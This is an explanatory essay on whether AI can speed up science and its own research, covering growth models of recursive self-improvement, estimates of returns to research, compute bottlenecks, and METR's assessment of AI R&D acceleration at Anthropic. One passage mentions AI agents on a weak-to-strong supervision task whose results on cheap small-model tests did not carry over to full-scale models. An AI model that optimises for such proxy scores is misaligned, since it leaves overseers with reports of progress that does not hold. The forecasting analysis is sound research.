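A computer simulation can replace some slow tests with fast ones, though its results are only a proxy for what would happen in the laboratory. Suppose the true quality of candidate drugs is normally distributed and a simulation predicts it with a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of a million simulated candidates is on average 2.43 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. The best of 100 random candidates tested perfectly in a laboratory is slightly better, at 2.51.

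The simulation and the laboratory work much better together. If the laboratory tests the 100 candidates that scored highest among the million, the best of them averages about 4.2. The laboratory would have to test roughly 40,000 random candidates to do as well. A mediocre simulation can therefore make each laboratory test several hundred times as productive. The gain is smaller if the simulation overrates one kind of molecule, because that kind will then fill the top 100.

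Such simulations are getting faster. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped the software company Schrödinger train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. A manager at Schrödinger says that faster models let companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. A fourfold speedup alone would cut four months to one, so the rest of that improvement must come from elsewhere.

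Software can also extract more information from the same measurements. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. This is a small example of what Amodei means when he rejects the view that AI can analyse biological data but never improve their quality.

An experiment on AI research showed the danger of testing on cheap substitutes. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Supervision by the weak model alone set the floor for performance, and training on correct answers set the ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. They ran their tests on small models, which kept each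 test cheap, but their result did not transfer cleanly to the full-scale models that mattered.

### How short a clinical trial can be

Trials can be shorter when drugs work better. Under a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, and one with a *d* of 0.5 needs 64. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has significant side effects that doctors have to measure carefully.

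He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. Approval was fast partly because the vaccines worked very well, but the pandemic also helped, since a vaccine trial has to wait until enough people in the placebo group fall ill. That takes far longer for a rare disease.

Side effects are no easier to find when a drug works well. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Some harms also take years to appear, and Anthropic lists a drug's effects over decades of use among the things that more intelligence cannot speed up.

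Amodei hopes for a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that shows within months whether an anti-ageing drug will extend life. Researchers could sometimes check such a marker without waiting decades, by measuring it in blood samples that hospitals froze 30 years ago and comparing the results with how long the donors lived. That would show whether the marker predicts ageing in people who never took the new drug. But a drug might change the marker without slowing ageing, and researchers would have to follow the patients who took it to rule that out.

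## AI systems that do AI research

When an AI system does AI research, each improvement to it may help it find the next one. A chess engine has no such loop, because getting better at chess does not make it better at designing chess engines. Forecasts of a fast takeoff mostly depend on this loop. A strong loop could bring AI to even a distant ceiling within a few years or less, while a weak one could leave it far below the ceiling for decades.

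### The dispute since 1965

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than its designer and how long each design would take. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing assumption explicit, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation (Yampolskiy, 2017, *The Singularity May Be Near*).

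Yudkowsky treated this assumption as an open economic question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns an AI would get on *cognitive reinvestment*, or using its mental work to improve its own abilities. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each split atom splits more than one other on average and dies out if it splits fewer. His main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do vastly more, so returns did not diminish steeply over that stretch of evolution. But this is weak evidence about how well a mind can improve itself, because natural selection made those improvements and much of what people can do comes from language and accumulated culture.

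In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) objects that recalcitrance may rise as a system improves. Suppose optimisation power always equals intelligence, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches 148 after five years. If recalcitrance also equals intelligence, intelligence grows by 1 a year and reaches only 6 over the same period.

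Benthall also argues that an agent can't do much to improve its own predictions without outside help. Its calculations can't be better than perfect or run faster than its hardware allows. It can intelligently choose better starting assumptions only by learning from data, which it has to collect from the world. These limits are real, but the argument doesn't show how far away they are. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

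Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that an AI could improve itself forever and still not get far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy correctly replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, which at one generation a month would be more than a thousand years. Gains like these could produce a fast takeoff only if the generations also became much shorter.

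Walsh thinks a stronger objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. AlphaEvolve has since sped up part of the training of Google's models, so his 2016 claim that people had made every improvement to deep learning algorithms no longer holds. Yampolskiy answers Walsh's objection by saying that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. This is true by definition, but such a system might still make slow progress if the research is hard enough.

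The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find. In the computer chip industry, a standard example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. But better chips did not add to the number of chip researchers. If better software does more research, the supply of research grows along with the difficulty of finding ideas, and the outcome depends on which grows faster.

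### A growth model with a ceiling

A simple model compares the two. Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the total research done so far, with

*A* = *kR*^*r*.

The exponent *r*, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. Suppose AI now does all the research, so *R* grows at rate *A*. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research per month.

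For *A* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing that research is now twice as fast, so the doubling takes

2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long. With *r* = 2, each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the last but takes 29 per cent less time. With *r* = 0.8, each needs 2.4 times as much research and takes 19 per cent longer. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's point does not settle whether progress speeds up.

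The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that progress stops at a ceiling. A ceiling of ten doublings is about 1,000 times the starting level, and a ceiling of twenty doublings is about a million times that level.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a ceiling of ten doublings | Time to a ceiling of twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |
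| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 38 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 148 months | 82 years |

The time software takes to reach a ceiling depends on *r* as well as on the ceiling's height. Software reaches a ceiling of ten doublings in 20 months or in more than 12 years, depending on *r*. Making the ceiling a thousand times higher adds less than three weeks if *r* is 2, but about 70 years if *r* is 0.8.

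If the first doubling took two years instead of six months, all the times in the table would be four times as long, and even with *r* = 2 the software would need more than six years to reach the lower ceiling. The model overestimates the speed of progress near the ceiling because it keeps *r* constant until progress suddenly stops. Real improvements would probably become harder to find well before then.

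### Estimates of the returns to research

When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. They assume that research input, which includes staff and computing power for experiments, also triples each year. That makes *r* about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

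Other estimates of efficiency growth that they list give very different values of *r*. The same calculation gives an *r* of 1.1 if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Another team, counting only the first stage of training, found growth of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which implies an *r* of 0.8, and 1.5-fold for small ones, which implies 0.4. The published evidence is therefore consistent with both a rapid acceleration and a loop that dies out.

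Estimates for other software also differ. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated an *r* of about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on Epoch AI's work when they argued in 2025 that automated AI research could plausibly cause accelerating progress. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also draws heavily on that work, and uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2. Because both analyses rely on the same data, their agreement adds little evidence.

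Some economists are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each further gain has taken more resources. They think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The growing difficulty of finding ideas does lower *r*, but *r* can still be above 1.

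### How much more efficient software could become

Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI can do all AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings, so even their lowest estimate roughly matches the higher ceiling in the table. These gains would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, which includes growth in computing power.

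These figures come largely from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of its authors called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable. Davidson and Houlden combined the range with their other assumptions and found about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce at least ten. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

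Individual parts of the software can have much lower limits on improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50 per cent of what a chip can do, so no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If AI improves only such parts, it may cause what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the parts it cannot improve account for most of the cost.

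In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements together made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the speed-up took around 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person.

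AI agents had contributed little to this record. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches may pick very quickly at first and then run out of apples it can reach. A burst of AI-made improvements is therefore weak evidence that the improvements will continue at the same rate.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

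Researchers in AI have to test their ideas on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments. If AI provided a thousand times as much research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

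A fixed supply of chips limits research speed only if labour is a poor substitute for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. Research speed has a limit if this elasticity is below 1, as in the earlier example of physical capacity and intelligence, where it was 0.5. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour and computing power were equally important at the start.

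| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on wages, chip prices, staff and computing power at four AI companies. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let research keep speeding up without more chips. The estimate fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models. Under that assumption, a company that has ten times as many chips but also builds models ten times as large can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

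Experiments on small models would avoid the problem if their results carried over to large ones. Better researchers could also stop hopeless experiments early, and more efficient software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. However, the research that found faster progress for the largest models suggests that some improvements only help at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing. The supply of chips alone then limits ability. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed supply of chips,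 researchers might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

Even if today's number of chips limits progress, companies can buy more. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. This wider loop can keep progress going, but it is slower because factories, data centres and power stations take time to build.

### How strong the loop is now

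In the growth model, doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research. That assumption may be roughly right once AI does all the research and computing power is not a bottleneck, but people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to estimate the current relationship between software efficiency and research.

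Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. With *r* = 1, the loop can sustain an acceleration only if that increase at least doubles research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's best public model had gained 16 points since February 2025. In a survey, the company's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive, compared with little or no clear benefit at the start of that period, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 per cent instead of the required 100, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

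This result depends heavily on both inputs. If *r* is 2, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent per point, and the same survey figure implies self-sustaining acceleration. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain was only 1.5-fold, the loop has about a sixth of the strength it needs when *r* is 1. Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

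Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit per point has been rising, so a past average may understate the current value. In a July note about the paper, METR researchers who worked on it wrote that they could not rule out a rapid and long-lasting acceleration (METR, 2026).

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing this number. A company can therefore double its rate of progress even though its self-improvement loop is too weak to keep accelerating.

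### Measurements inside AI companies

Most evidence about the speed of AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company said it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

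In May, outside researchers at METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claims about automated research. They considered the staff survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

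The estimated acceleration depends heavily on how it is measured. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. The index also measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate gains in other work.

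Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If compute growth did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall figure. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that software efficiency used to grow threefold. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress has to become about three times as fast.

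In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that the company was progressing 12 times as fast, because limited computing power and slower tasks would still hold it back.

We can't tell from the measured speed-up how close those limits are. By the formula behind the elasticity table, a threefold speed-up is about what we would see if staff were 12 times as productive and the elasticity were 0.8, or if they were only 6 times as productive and the elasticity were 2.6. On a fixed number of chips, research could become at most 16 times as fast in the first case, but could speed up without limit in the second.

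Counting code has similar problems. Kwa analyzed an eightfold increase in code per engineer at Anthropic. In a discussion of that analysis, one reader notes that an engineer who used to spend half her time coding could finish at most twice as many projects if each still needed as much other work. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write code they once would have thought not worth the effort, such as programs to test more ideas, so each extra line probably contributes less than before.

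METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

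OpenAI reports a large increase in its use of AI for research. In a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The company also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure how much AI OpenAI uses, and its research results could be growing much more slowly.

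In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. He writes that this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted. He argues that the forecasts rely on tests with clear right answers, while real research is messier. By contrast, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers found that some extrapolations, which it called tentative, had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

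Naam's finding and METR's could both be correct. They studied different companies, and an AI can greatly speed up a researcher by doing many short tasks even if it rarely completes a long one alone. But a loop that depends on people to choose and connect those tasks can't run much faster than people can do that work.

### Better at research, but not at everything

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could become very good at programming, mathematics and AI research while improving slowly at running a company or treating patients. Researchers who tested only the narrow abilities might mistake this for a general takeoff, since an imperfect measure can be most misleading when a system selects strongly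 for high scores on it.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody becomes good at most tasks without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Automated researchers could not easily replace those data with simulations, because they could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. On this view, AI would have to be widely used in the real world before it could master most jobs, which would make a takeoff much slower.

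The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, is more optimistic about automated research. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at, where great persistence turns up many easy gains that people have missed. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow research might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve broad abilities. Such an algorithm might learn a job from a hundred examples instead of a million. For many jobs, though, someone would still have to collect those examples, because nobody has recorded how people do the work.
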